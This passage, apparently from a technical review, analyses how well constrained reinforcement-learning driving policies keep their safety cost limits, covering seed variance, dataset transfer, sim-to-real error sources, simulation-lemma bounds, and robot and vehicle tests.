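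Some of the improvement on Hard probably comes from cars that drive less. With CLIP, 28.6% of episodes had no cost and almost no reward, compared with 5.2% for the baseline. The CLIP policies also seem to have made less progress, although the mean return, excluding the bonus, rose from −653 to −468. The returns and costs in all six rows roughly fit a reward that subtracts 5 points at every step with a cost, the same amount that Li and colleagues' reward subtracts for a crash. Adding those points back leaves about 96 for the baseline and 58 with CLIP.

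Some policies trained on recorded driving have met their limits. In *Latent Safety-Constrained Policy Approach for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Koirala, Jiang and colleagues (2024) compared methods that learn from a fixed set of recorded drives, without driving during training. Their method, LSPC-O, first learns which actions in the recordings tend to lead to low costs, then looks for the most rewarding action among them. They report the cost divided by the limit, so a value below 1 meets the limit. On nine MetaDrive datasets, LSPC-O scored between 0.01 and 0.57. Its average reward was 0.72, where 1 is roughly the best return seen for the task. Another method, CPQ, kept its cost to 0.06 mainly by achieving almost nothing, with a reward of −0.06.

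Each of these values is an average over three limits, so it can hide a violation of one of them. A policy with a cost of 12 under limits of 10, 20 and 40 would score 0.7 on average, although it broke the first limit. Averaging over datasets can hide violations too. A third method, CDT, averaged 0.80 over the nine datasets but scored 2.41 on one of them.

### What a few training runs can show

Training the same method twice can produce quite different policies. Researchers measure this variation by repeating training with several random seeds, which are numbers that set a program's random choices, such as the initial values in its networks.

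Tetteh and Fleming trained a second group of CLIP policies to test a new setting, but the setting never took effect, so they accidentally got a direct measure of how much results vary between groups with the same configuration. On the four Hard seeds that the groups share, catastrophe rates differed by 11.5 percentage points, almost as much as the 12.2-point improvement over the baseline.

Across both groups, the catastrophe rates of individual Hard policies ranged from 0% to 48%, with a standard deviation of 13.1 points. If two methods are equally good and a researcher trains $n$ policies with each, the difference between their average rates has a standard error of

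$$13.1\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}.$$

Chance alone would produce differences of up to about 21 points in 95% of comparisons with three policies per method, 16 points with five, and 11 points with ten. The improvement on Hard, measured with ten policies per method, is therefore only just larger than chance would usually produce. With four policies per group, chance would produce a difference of 11.5 points or more about one time in five. Reliably distinguishing two methods that differ by 5 points would take more than 50 policies per method.

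More test episodes don't solve this problem. The Hard baseline's 500 test episodes come from only ten policies. The standard error of its catastrophe rate is 2.1 points if the episodes are treated as independent, but 3.9 points when calculated from the spread between policies.

The same experiments show that results from only a few seeds can mislead. Tetteh and Fleming tried three sets of sentences for CLIP. On the first three seeds, the sets reduced the Hard catastrophe rate by 18.7, 5.3 and 7.3 points, so the first set looked far better than the others. On all ten seeds, the reductions were closer, at 12.2, 9.4 and 11.2 points.

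The test procedure may matter as much. In an earlier version, the team used 20 episodes per policy, random traffic and one simulator that carried over some state between episodes. CLIP then seemed to reduce catastrophes on Medium from 41.0% to 26.0% and to make little difference on Hard. With 50 episodes, fixed traffic and a fresh simulator each time, CLIP showed a benefit only on Hard. The policies also differed between the two tests, so the procedure may not be the only cause.

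Other methods and tasks may vary less between runs. Still, two or three runs can show that one method is safer than another only if the difference is very large or there is evidence that repeated training gives similar results.

### New roads and noisy sensors

Tetteh and Fleming unintentionally tested on roads from the training pool. They trained on a pool of 10,000 scenarios and requested numbers 10,000 to 10,049 for the test, but the program keeps only the remainder after dividing by 10,000, so it used scenarios 0 to 49. Nobody recorded which scenarios had come up in training. A run of one million steps contains about 1,000 full-length episodes, so if every scenario was equally likely to be chosen, each test road had about a 10% chance of having appeared in training. If episodes lasted only 250 steps on average, the chance was 33%. Many of the test roads may therefore have been new to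 the policy, but they came from the same generator with the same settings.

Li and colleagues tested how policies without a cost limit drive on new roads. A policy trained on a single generated road did much worse on unseen ones, and this gap closed as the number of training roads grew. Training on more generated roads didn't improve driving on road layouts recorded by Waymo, a self-driving car company, but replacing some of the generated roads with recorded ones did.

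In *Learning Safe Autonomous Driving Policies Using Predictive Safety Representations*, Keswani and Bhattacharyya (2025) replayed recorded traffic scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset and nuPlan in MetaDrive, with other vehicles that react to the learning car. They trained each policy on 5,000 scenes from one dataset and tested it on 1,000 separate scenes from each dataset. The cost is 2 for a collision with a vehicle or pedestrian and 2 for leaving the road.

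The team tested whether a policy drives more safely when it also receives a forecast of the next costly event. A "steps-to-cost" model uses the current observation to estimate how many steps remain until that event, giving a probability for each two-step interval up to 60 steps ahead. To train the model, the team labelled every step in each recorded episode with the number of steps to the next cost. The policy receives the model's probabilities along with its normal observation. The table gives the mean cost per scene for five constrained algorithms, first without the forecast and then with it.

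| Algorithm | Trained and tested on Waymo | Trained on nuPlan, tested on Waymo | Trained and tested on nuPlan | Trained on Waymo, tested on nuPlan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 2.00 / 1.52 | 2.12 / 2.63 | 3.26 / 1.33 | 2.13 / 0.86 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 2.03 / 1.54 | 3.49 / 1.45 | 1.57 / 1.15 | 2.85 / 1.61 |
| TRPO-PID | 1.15 / 1.22 | 2.95 / 5.43 | 2.49 / 5.17 | 9.70 / 3.25 |
| OnCRPO | 2.61 / 1.60 | 7.61 / 3.81 | 1.56 / 3.52 | 2.50 / 4.56 |
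| P3O | 1.96 / 1.25 | 2.22 / 2.68 | 3.24 / 2.75 | 3.23 / 1.79 |

Keswani and Bhattacharyya don't state a cost limit, so we can't tell from these numbers whether any policy met one. But a policy that meets a limit on one dataset could break it on another. PPO-Lagrangian trained on nuPlan without the forecast has a cost of 1.57 on nuPlan and 3.49 on Waymo, so it would meet a limit of 2 on nuPlan but not on Waymo. For comparison, replaying the recorded drives gives a cost of 0.07 on nuPlan and 0.16 on Waymo.

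On Waymo scenes, nine of the ten policies trained on nuPlan had a higher cost than their counterparts trained on Waymo. On nuPlan scenes, half of the policies trained on Waymo had a higher cost than their counterparts trained on nuPlan. Keswani and Bhattacharyya suggest that Waymo's greater variety helps, since its scenes have longer routes and average 85 vehicles, compared with 52 in nuPlan.

The forecast reduced the cost in 13 of the 20 comparisons. PPO-Lagrangian was the only algorithm whose cost fell in all four columns, and Keswani and Bhattacharyya recommend combining it with the forecast for safety-critical uses. On the unfamiliar dataset, however, the combination's success rate in reaching its destination fell from 75% to 60% on Waymo and from 65% to 49% on nuPlan. The team used only four seeds, and its significance tests compare results across 1,000 scenes, not across training runs.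 The tests can therefore show that particular policies differ, but not that the difference would survive retraining.

Keswani and Bhattacharyya also added random noise to the laser readings fed to policies trained on Waymo. The cost of CPO without the forecast rose from about 2 to over 10 even at fairly low noise, while with the forecast it stayed below 3 at every level they tried. With the forecast, the steering and acceleration commands also changed much less. The readings have a range of 50 metres, so noise of 10% of that range means a typical error of 5 metres per reading. These errors were purely random, whereas fog, rain or a misaligned sensor would distort many readings in the same direction. The team left realistic sensor faults to future work.

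### Severe episodes behind an acceptable average

Only one policy in Tetteh and Fleming's test met the cost limit of 25, a baseline policy on Medium with a mean cost of 17.0. Of its 50 episodes, 46 had a cost of 25 or less, one had a cost between 25 and 100, and three had costs above 100. At that 6% rate of catastrophes, a test of 20 independent episodes would contain none 29% of the time, and the policy would look safer than it is.

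The costs in Keswani and Bhattacharyya's experiment are just as uneven. On Waymo scenes, PPO-Lagrangian with the forecast has a mean cost of 1.54, less than one costly step per scene, but a standard deviation of 7.13. A few scenes must therefore account for much of the total. Weighting each scene by its cost shows how severe they are:

$$\frac{1.54^2+7.13^2}{1.54}\approx35.$$

On average, then, a unit of cost comes from a scene with a total cost of about 35, or 17 costly steps. Without the forecast, the mean cost is 2.03, but the same calculation gives a similar total of 34. For this algorithm, the forecast seems to have made costly scenes rarer but no milder. Measured by average cost, which is what the limit applies to, that is an improvement of a quarter.

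## Why a limit kept in simulation can be broken on a vehicle

Suppose the example car's trained policy meets its limit in the simulator. The policy keeps the car in its lane at 15 m/s, the cost is the line-crossing indicator, and the limit is 1% of time steps. The car's lateral deviation follows a normal distribution centred on the middle of the lane, with a standard deviation of 0.31 metres. The car touches a line when it deviates 0.8 metres to either side, so it is on or over a line in 1.0% of steps, exactly at the limit.

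When the same policy drives a real car, the car might settle to one side of the lane centre or wander more widely around it than it did in simulation.

| Change on the real car | Share of steps on or over a line |
|---|---|
| None | 1.0% |
| Settles 0.1 m to one side | 1.4% |
| Settles 0.2 m to one side | 2.7% |
| Deviations spread 10% wider | 1.9% |
| Deviations spread 20% wider | 3.2% |

All of these changes are small next to a 3.5-metre lane, and all of them break the limit.

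Maghsoumi and Fallah (2026), in *Bridging the Sim-to-Real Gap under Real-Time Constraints in Autonomous Racing*, sort the causes into three layers. The physical layer covers the vehicle and the road, including tyres, grip and motors. The cyber layer covers the sensors and the estimates software makes from their data, such as the car's position. The execution layer covers the computer that runs the policy, especially its timing. They argue that failures rarely come from one layer alone, because an error in one changes the conditions under which the others operate. The paper presents a framework but no measurements, so the evidence for each layer has to come from other work.

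### Tyres, steering and motors

A simulator needs numbers for everything that affects the car's motion. Engineers can weigh the car and measure its wheelbase, but *Race to Recovery* (2026) notes that tyre parameters and the lag of the steering and drive cannot be measured directly. The paper describes the usual way to estimate them. Its team drove the vehicle by hand, replayed the same commands in simulation, and chose the parameter values that brought the two paths closest together. The team then checked the result on drives it had not used for fitting. The fitted values are only reliable in conditions similar to those of the recorded drives, so worn tyres or a wet road can make them wrong.

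A simulated car can also turn accurately in one direction and poorly in the other. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco, 2025) compared a small camera-equipped car with its simulated copy under identical steering commands. The real car's average turning radius was 1.79 metres to the left and 1.14 metres to the right, while the simulated car's was about 0.98 metres both ways. The simulated car also braked too weakly, but its lower speed largely offset this error. It stopped in 0.16 metres, close to the real car's 0.18, but it was travelling a third slower when it braked, and stopping distance normally grows with the square of speed.

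A lane-keeping policy partly corrects such errors, because it steers back when the car drifts. But if it responds only to the current deviation and heading, it steers harder only when the deviation is larger. A car that turns too wide in left-hand bends therefore settles to the right of the centre and stays there until the bend ends. The slope of the road can have a similar effect. In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), which compared track tests with simulations of the same scenarios, the simulated car turned more sharply than the real one, possibly because the real one was driving slightly uphill.

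Motors also take time to respond. *Drifting in the Future* (2026) reports that a test vehicle's steering angle lagged 140 milliseconds behind the command on average, and its engine torque 280 milliseconds. The steering overshot during quick movements, which a simple lag model could not reproduce. *On learning racing policies with reinforcement learning* (2025) reports that a policy trained without the lag steered late on the real car and was significantly slower than one trained with it. Similarly, *DRL-Based Pose Control for Double-Ackermann Robots Under Actuation Uncertainties* (2026) reports that adding limits on steering acceleration during training made a wheeled robot's policy transfer much better, even to another simulator.

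### Sensors and lighting

On a real car, the policy receives an estimate of lane position from camera images or laser readings, and shadows, glare and worn paint add errors to that estimate. The policy responds to an error as if the car had moved, so it steers more than it needs to and the car wanders more widely.

Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco separated sensor errors from errors in the car's motion. They tested a conventional driving system that finds obstacles with a laser-based depth sensor, on a course with one obstacle in a bend and another just after it. The system completed all eight simulated runs but failed in four of eight real ones, with two collisions and two lane departures. When they gave the planner the true obstacle positions, it completed all eight runs in both settings. The motion errors were still present, so they weren't enough to cause the failures alone. With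 only eight runs in each setting, a split of four failures to none would occur by chance about 8% of the time (counting splits in either direction), but the result with true positions also suggests that sensor errors contributed.

The same team trained a neural network to steer from camera images, using real images from one room. In a second room, with a different floor, background and lane markings, the network left the road in all three real runs and in none of the simulated ones. On the harder course in the first room, it failed all five simulated runs and none of the real ones. Tests on simulated images can therefore miss a failure or produce one that would not happen on the car. Neither system learned by reinforcement learning, and the small car and plain graphics may exaggerate the gap between simulation and reality, but a learned policy that steers from images faces the same problem.

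### Delay and computing time

At 15 m/s, a car travels 1.5 metres during a 0.1-second delay before a correction starts. If it's pointing 5 degrees away from the lane direction, it moves $1.5\times\sin5^\circ=0.13$ metres sideways in that distance. Its sideways speed is 1.3 m/s, so with an opposing sideways acceleration of 3 m/s² it moves another 0.28 metres before the drift stops. The table shows how far the car gets from the lane centre if it starts 0.2 metres off.

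| Total delay | Distance before the correction starts | Sideways movement in that distance | Largest deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 0 m | 0 m | 0.48 m |
| 0.1 s | 1.5 m | 0.13 m | 0.62 m |
| 0.2 s | 3.0 m | 0.26 m | 0.75 m |
| 0.3 s | 4.5 m | 0.39 m | 0.88 m |

The totals use unrounded values and ignore the few centimetres by which the front corner leads. With a delay of 0.3 seconds, the car crosses the line at 0.8 metres, so a manoeuvre that had zero cost in the simulator now has a positive cost.

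Delays of this size are realistic. The 140-millisecond steering lag alone is longer than 0.1 seconds. Lambertenghi and colleagues' camera delivered an image every 50 milliseconds, and their network took about 15 milliseconds to process it. Together, these three delays could reach 0.2 seconds on a car that had them all.

Because of delay, the policy may also send a stronger steering command before the previous one takes effect, so the car turns too far and has to swing back. *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (2026) cites work showing that a policy can avoid this if its input includes the commands already sent that have not yet taken effect. Without them, the next state depends on information missing from the input, which breaks the Markov assumption behind the CMDP. The same paper cites a 2018 experiment in which a robot trained in simulation succeeded in 89% of real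 trials, but in only 29% when training left out random variation in the delay.

Average delay can be misleading, and Maghsoumi and Fallah recommend reporting the whole distribution, including the slowest cycles. Suppose the computer normally takes 20 milliseconds to choose an action, but one time in 1,000 another program holds it up and it takes 300. The average rises only to 20.3 milliseconds. But at ten decisions per second, a long delay occurs about every 100 seconds, and a car travelling at 15 metres per second covers 4.5 metres on an old command each time. A simulator that pauses until the policy has answered leaves out the effect of these delays. Running the same software on a different computer can also change the driving, and *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* lists this among the possible reasons why its simulations and track tests differed.

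### Other road users

Racing alone on a track involves no traffic, and the three layers leave traffic out. In *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) treat other road users and their behaviour as a separate part of a test, which can be simulated or real whether the car itself is simulated or real.

Errors in simulated traffic differ from errors in tyre grip because a policy can learn to depend on how other drivers react. Suppose every simulated driver brakes when the example car pulls out around the parked vehicle. Pulling out without waiting for a gap then adds nothing to the policy's collision cost. If the policy relies on an oncoming driver to brake in 20% of its passes, and one real driver in ten doesn't brake in time, 2% of passes end in a collision. Those collisions alone use up a limit of 0.02, although the policy's collision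 cost in the simulator was zero.

### Rankings that change on the vehicle

Some policies can get worse than others when moved from simulation to a real car, so a designer can't always use simulation to pick the best one. Maghsoumi and Fallah use the term "performance flip" for cases where the best policy in simulation does worse than its competitors on hardware. They suggest that this typically happens when a policy learns to rely on something unrealistic in the simulation, such as perfectly smooth motion or ideal sensors.

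In *Comparing deep reinforcement learning architectures for autonomous racing*, Evans, Jordaan and Engelbrecht (2023) trained three kinds of policy for F1Tenth, a one-tenth-scale racing car. The full-planning policy received a laser scan, the car's speed and steering angle, and points along the track's centre line. The trajectory-tracking policy received the speed and steering angle, plus points and target speeds along a precomputed racing line. The end-to-end policy received only two laser scans and the speed.

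Evans and colleagues compared the driving performance of full-planning, tracking and end-to-end policies, without setting cost limits. In simulation, the full-planning policy was the most robust and the end-to-end policy did worst. On the real car, the full-planning and tracking policies swerved rapidly from side to side, while the end-to-end policy transferred best and completed the test track at up to 5 m/s. One plausible reason is that the other two policies needed the car's position on a map, which the real car had to estimate. If the ranking of policies by cost can also change between simulation and the real car, the policy with the lowest simulated cost may not have the lowest cost on the vehicle.

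### When the car has to measure its own cost

A real car also has to measure the cost differently from a simulator. It has to calculate its lane cost from an estimated position, and contact is harder to detect. A light scrape, unlike a hard impact, may not show up clearly in the car's acceleration.

The effect of position errors depends on whether the policy steers by the same position estimate that is used to record the cost. If the errors affect only the recorded cost, and are random with a standard deviation of 0.1 metres, a car that actually crosses the line in 1.0% of steps appears to cross it in 1.4%, so the recorded cost is too high.

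Suppose a badly aligned camera shifts every position estimate by 0.2 metres. The policy steers to centre the estimated position, so the real car drives 0.2 metres off centre. It crosses the line in 2.7% of steps, but the rate calculated from its own estimates is still 1.0%, so the limit appears to be met. More driving with the same camera would never reveal the error. Checking for it requires an independent measurement, such as one from the motion-capture system that Lambertenghi and colleagues set up around their track. That system located a reference object's markers with an average error of 0.4 millimetres, but it required four cameras around a small indoor course.

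Some costs can't be measured on the road. A camera can't measure a lane crossing where there are no lane markings. A cost based on the RSS safe distance depends on how hard the vehicle in front could brake, which the car behind can only assume. The simulator supplies these missing values, so the designer can still train with such costs, but nobody can then check whether the real vehicle keeps within the original limit.

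### How far the cost return can move

A standard result in reinforcement learning limits how much a policy's cost return can change between simulator and reality. Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, use a version that goes back to work by Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh in 2002. If $J_C(\pi)$ is the real cost return and $\tilde J_C(\pi)$ the simulated one, then

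$$\left|J_C(\pi)-\tilde J_C(\pi)\right|\le\frac{c_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\left(\varepsilon_0+\frac{\gamma\,\varepsilon_T}{1-\gamma}\right).$$

Here $c_{\max}$ is the largest cost at one step and $\gamma$ is the cost discount factor. The mismatch in starting conditions is $\varepsilon_0$, and the mismatch in the next state is $\varepsilon_T$, averaged over the states and actions that the policy encounters in simulation. Both use the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. *Exploration and Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator* (2026) explains this distance by pairing each simulated outcome with a real one so that as many pairs as possible match exactly. The distance is the share of pairs that still differ. A mismatch of 1% thus means that the simulated and real next states can match exactly 99 times out of 100.

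With $\gamma=0.99$ and costs of at most 1, the highest possible cost return is 100. If the starting conditions match and $\varepsilon_T$ is 1%, the bound is

$$\frac{1}{0.01}\times\frac{0.99\times0.01}{0.01}=99.$$

A policy with no simulated cost could therefore have almost any real cost, so the bound is almost useless. The bound is so large because each mismatch can affect up to 100 points of later cost, and a new mismatch can occur at every step.

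Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, show that this counts some mismatches more than once. Once the real car has gone a different way from the simulated one, it can't diverge from it a second time. If $\varepsilon$ is the largest mismatch in any state, their bound is

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}-\frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-\varepsilon)}.$$

| Mismatch per step | Standard bound | Lobel and Parr's bound |
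|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| 0.1% | 9.9 | 9.0 |
| 1% | 99 | 50 |
| 4% | 396 | 80 |

Lobel and Parr's bound is the tightest possible without further assumptions, because they construct a case that reaches it. Applied to driving, the simulated car in this case never leaves its lane, while the real car has a 1% chance of leaving at each step and never returns once it has left. The real car's cost return is about 50, compared with 0 in simulation.

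Real cars usually return to their lane. If each departure lasted ten steps, or one second, the same 1% mismatch would give a cost return of about 9. The bound covers the worst case for a mismatch of a given size, so a bound of 99 is not evidence that the real gap is large.

A mismatch of 1% may also be optimistic, because total variation ignores how far apart two states are. Suppose the next position varies randomly with a standard deviation of 1 centimetre, and the real car ends up 1 millimetre further left on average. The mismatch is then 4%, and even Lobel and Parr's bound is 80, although a millimetre hardly matters to a driver. If the motion had no randomness, the same millimetre would give a mismatch of 100%. SPiDR, by As and colleagues, uses a distance that accounts for how far apart the outcomes are.

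Tangri and Calliess assume that the cost function is the same in both settings, so their bound leaves out measurement errors. Lobel and Parr's full formula has a separate term for the largest error in the cost of any state. This term is smaller for continuous costs. If the cost is lateral deviation in metres, capped at 1, a position error of 0.1 metres changes it by at most 0.1 per step, or 10 points out of 100. If the cost is 1 when the car crosses the line and 0 otherwise, the same error can change it from 0 to 1 when the car is close to the line, so the formula allows a change of all 100 points.

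### No margin at the limit

Constrained training tends to produce policies whose cost is right at the limit. Driving faster usually earns more reward but causes more line crossings. When the cost is below the limit, the Lagrange multiplier falls, which reduces the penalty for crossings and makes the extra speed worthwhile. Meeting the limit exactly is optimal in the simulator, but it leaves no margin, so any change on a real car that raises the cost breaks the limit.

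Differences between the simulator and the vehicle are more likely to raise the cost than to lower it, because training favours behaviour that earns reward without adding cost, including behaviour that relies on the simulator's errors. If the simulated tyres grip too well, cornering fast adds reward without adding cost, so the policy learns to corner fast. If they grip too little, the policy avoids cornering fast and the error does less harm.

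One remedy is to train with a stricter limit. Tangri and Calliess call the difference between the real and the simulated limit the simulation margin. In the running example, if the designer expects deviations to spread 10% wider on the road than in simulation, the policy must cross the line in no more than 0.46% of simulated steps to stay within the 1% limit on the vehicle, so the margin takes up more than half the limit.

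The general bound requires a much stricter training target. A 1% limit on the crossing rate corresponds to a discounted cost return of about 1. At a mismatch of 0.01%, the bound is 0.99, which is small compared with the maximum of 100 but almost as large as the limit. To guarantee the limit through the bound, the designer would have to train for a cost return of 0.01, or one crossing step in 10,000. At a mismatch of 1%, the bound cannot guarantee the limit even for a policy with no cost in simulation.

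### Measuring the mismatch

To choose a sensible margin, a designer needs some idea of how wrong the simulator is, but studies rarely measure all of its error. Of the 235 studies that Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues examined, only 61 reported measurements from more than one of four groups: sensors, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes. A study that compares only camera images, for example, can't show whether the differences change how often the car leaves its lane.

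Sangeerth and Jagtap (2025), in *Quantification of Sim2Real Gap via Neural Simulation Gap Function*, try to measure the mismatch separately for every state and command. They start with a simple mathematical model, which predicts the next state $f(x,u)$ from a state $x$ and a command $u$. A more detailed simulator gives $\hat f(x,u)$ instead. They look for a function $g$ that satisfies

$$\left|\hat f_i(x,u)-f_i(x,u)\right|\le g_i(x,u)$$

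for each component $i$ of the state, such as the position along one axis. Unlike total variation, $g$ has physical units. It can also be small on a straight road and large in a fast bend, which tells the designer where the model is unreliable.

To find $g$, they sample states and commands closely across their range, run both models for one step from each sample, and measure the difference between the two predictions. They then train a neural network whose output is at least as large as this difference at every sample, while keeping its highest value low. A fixed allowance, based on how quickly the network's output and the difference can change, covers the points between samples. They then design a controller that stays safe for every next state within $g$ of the simple model's prediction.

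In the main example, a wheeled robot has to reach a target without hitting obstacles. The controller designed with the simple model alone hit an obstacle in the detailed simulator. The robot reached the target safely when the design included the gap function.

However, the guarantee is loose, because the error it allows can be as large as the robot's movement in a single step. The network's estimate of the gap in one position coordinate reaches 0.11, and the constants in the paper add about 0.20 for the points between samples. The total is about 0.31, while the robot can move at most 0.3 per step.

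The method also needs far more data for a car. The robot in this example has two state variables and two commands. A car with six state variables and two commands would have $10^{16}$ combinations if each could take 100 values.

Sangeerth and Jagtap measured the gap between a model and a simulator, and they leave real-world use to future work. A simulator can start from any chosen state, but nobody can repeatedly put a real car at exactly 15 m/s, 0.2 metres off centre and angled 5 degrees from the lane. Tangri and Calliess's method uses data from real operation to bound a new policy's cost directly, without measuring the gap.

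## What has been measured on robots, model cars and full-size vehicles

The direct way to test whether a policy keeps its limit on a vehicle is to record the cost used in training while the policy drives and compare the total with the limit. Of the five studies compared here, only *Safe CoR* (2024) does this. It trained policies under a cost limit and ran them on a Jackal, a small four-wheeled robot made by Clearpath. *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2026) also trained under a limit and used the same type of robot, but did not report the cost from its robot runs.

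The other three used full-size vehicles and trained without a cost limit. *Sim2Real-AD* (Huang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tested an electric Ford van in three staged scenarios. *MILER* (Steinecker, Trescher and colleagues, 2026) ran two vehicles round a test track with hairpin bends, obstacles and patches of tall grass. *TreeIRL* (Tomov, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared four planners on public roads in Las Vegas.

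| Study | Safety rule in training | Form of the rule | Counted on hardware | Amount of driving | Matching simulation figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Safe CoR* | Avoid hazard areas | Cost limit | Cost, violations | Probably three runs per method | Yes |
| He and colleagues | Stay 0.5 m from obstacles | Cost limit on the worst episodes | Successes, collisions, share of "safe" states | 500 runs | Yes, but none for cost |
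| Huang and colleagues | Avoid collisions and scenes that look dangerous | Reward | Successes, interventions | 20 runs in each of three scenarios | No |
| Steinecker and colleagues | Avoid collisions, unsafe speeds and leaving the route | Reward | Interventions, deviation from waypoints | 17.3 km | No |
| Tomov and colleagues | Avoid collisions, short gaps and red lights | Weighted terms in a search | Takeovers, discomfort | 268 miles for the main planner | Only for related events |

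### The same cost in simulation and on a robot

In *Safe CoR*, the robot had to reach a goal while avoiding hazard areas. The limit was an average cost of 0.025 per step, or 25 over a 1,000-step episode. The three constrained methods were CPO, SDAC and OffTRC. SDAC predicts the whole distribution of future cost, but here it limited only the average. OffTRC, a relative of TRC, limits the average cost of the worst quarter of episodes.

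The team also trained each method with demonstrations from two experts, one that ignored safety and one that put it first. A score between 0 and 1 rises as the robot's state gets closer to those of the expert that ignored safety. Training adds 0.1 times this score to the reward and 0.01 times to the cost, so imitating that expert increases both the reward and the cost that counts toward the limit.

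| Method | Cost in simulation (limit 25) | Cost on the robot (limit 25) | Violations in simulation | Violations on the robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDAC | 26.3 | 112.5 | 6.6 | 348.7 |
| SDAC with demonstrations | 23.2 | 58.1 | 2.4 | 40.7 |
| CPO | 17.8 | 36.2 | 2.0 | 19.3 |
| CPO with demonstrations | 12.9 | 12.6 | 1.4 | 0 |
| OffTRC | 18.0 | 16.5 | 1.1 | 0 |
| OffTRC with demonstrations | 14.5 | 17.3 | 0.3 | 0 |

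Five of the six methods met the limit in simulation, and three of those five also met it on the robot. A method's margin in simulation poorly predicted whether it would meet the limit on the robot. CPO and OffTRC had almost the same cost in simulation, but on the robot CPO's cost doubled and OffTRC's fell slightly.

The paper's main result is an 88% reduction in violations on the real robot. This matches SDAC's drop from 348.7 to 40.7, which still left its cost at more than twice the limit.

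The demonstrations may help partly by making the cost limit stricter. At a score of 0.5, they add 0.005 to the cost at every step, or 5 per episode, which leaves only 20 of the limit of 25 for the robot's own driving. This works like the simulation margin that Tangri and Calliess describe.

The cost and the number of violations measure different things. OffTRC had a cost of 16.5 on the robot with no violations, so the cost must start before the robot enters a hazard area. SDAC had 348.7 violations and a total cost of 112.5, so each violating step added at most 0.32 on average. At that rate, an episode could contain 78 violating steps and still meet the limit of 25.

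The reward was higher on the robot than in simulation for all six methods, and for CPO with demonstrations it more than doubled, from 7.4 to 16.3. The real course was therefore probably easier or laid out differently, so the change in cost reflects more than errors in the simulator. The team also left PPO with a Lagrange multiplier, the most common form of constrained training, and another Lagrangian method out of the robot tests because both had performed poorly.

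Jiang and colleagues made a similar comparison on a full-size car, but tested only one manoeuvre, a swerve. The safety cost of a constrained policy stayed at zero in that test. As and colleagues also tried constrained policies on a small race car.

### How much a few runs can show

Each violation count for the Jackal in the table is a whole number divided by 3, rounded to one decimal place: 348.7 is 1,046 divided by 3, 40.7 is 122 divided by 3, and 19.3 is 58 divided by 3. *Safe CoR* reports averages over three training seeds, so each figure probably comes from three runs, one for each seed.

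Three runs without a violation say little about how often violations happen. If each run has a probability $p$ of containing one, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing none in $n$ runs is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05,\qquad p=1-0.05^{1/n}.$$

| Runs without a violation | 95% upper bound on the violation rate |
|---|---|
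| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 149 | 2% |
| 500 | 0.6% |

For more than about 20 runs, the bound is close to $3/n$. To show that the example car crashes in no more than 2% of episodes, a designer needs 149 runs without a crash. If one crash occurs, the designer needs 236 runs.

A few runs can be even more misleading for an accumulated cost, because the average may depend on rare episodes, as it did in Tetteh and Fleming's MetaDrive test.

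The calculation also assumes that all runs are alike. Steinecker and colleagues' vehicles completed five full laps without a human intervention, which gives an upper bound of 45% on the chance of an intervention per lap. But repeated laps test the same bends and obstacles, so the bound doesn't apply to other tracks. Conditions also changed between laps. One vehicle drove through a narrow gap between obstacles on its first two laps. By its third, it was darker and raining, and the gap appeared too narrow in its sensor data. The vehicle stopped there, so the total distance was 17.3 km instead of 18 km.

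He and colleagues report collisions in 40 of 500 runs (8.0%) on the real robot. If the runs are independent, the true rate is probably between 6% and 11%. The team trained five policies, one per seed, and reports a collision rate of 8.0% ± 4.0 points and a success rate of 90.0% ± 6.3 points. This spread suggests that the runs may not be independent.

Rates that are all multiples of 10% can produce exactly those standard deviations. For example, collision rates of 10, 10, 10, 10 and 0% have a mean of 8% and a standard deviation of 4 points, and success rates of 80, 90, 90, 90 and 100% have a mean of 90% and a standard deviation of 6.3 points. With 100 runs per policy, each rate could be any whole percentage, so it would be a coincidence for all of them to be multiples of 10% unless runs from the same starting point tended to end the same way.

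Other combinations of rates could produce the same figures, so this is not certain. But if each policy drove ten routes ten times each, and got the same outcome every time it repeated a route, the 500 runs would carry about as much information as 50, and the plausible range for the collision rate would be 2% to 19%.

The simulated collision rate of 1.7% is also uncertain. In simulation, the team tested five policies on ten pairs of start and goal positions, but no whole number of collisions in those 50 runs gives 1.7%, while one collision in 60 runs would. If the true rate in simulation were 8%, 60 runs would produce at most one collision only about 4% of the time. Collisions therefore probably did become more frequent on the robot, but the true increase could easily be larger or smaller than the apparent fivefold one.

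### A safety rate that hardly changed

He and colleagues also report that the success rate fell from 98.3% in simulation to 90.0% on the robot, while the "safety rate" barely changed, from 99.1% to 99.2%, because of how it is defined.

During training, the cost is 1 at every step where the robot is less than 0.5 metres from an obstacle. A distance of less than 0.4 metres counts as a collision and ends the episode. The constraint is that the total cost, averaged over the worst tenth of episodes, may be at most 10.

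To enforce this, the training algorithm estimates the total cost that one episode in ten reaches or exceeds. After each batch, the estimate rises if more than a tenth of the episodes reached it and falls if fewer did. The policy receives this estimate as an allowance at the start of an episode, and each step that incurs a cost reduces the allowance. A neural network predicts a range of possible future costs, and the penalty in the policy update is the average of the predictions that exceed the remaining allowance.

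The Lagrange multiplier depends on the sum of the one-in-ten estimate and the mean cost, not on the tail average. It rises when that sum exceeds 10 and falls when it is below 10. Suppose 5% of episodes have a cost of 100 and the rest have none. The estimate is 0, because fewer than one episode in ten has any cost, and the mean cost is 5. The sum is therefore 5, and the multiplier falls. But the tail average is 50, five times the limit, because half of the worst tenth of episodes have a cost of 100.

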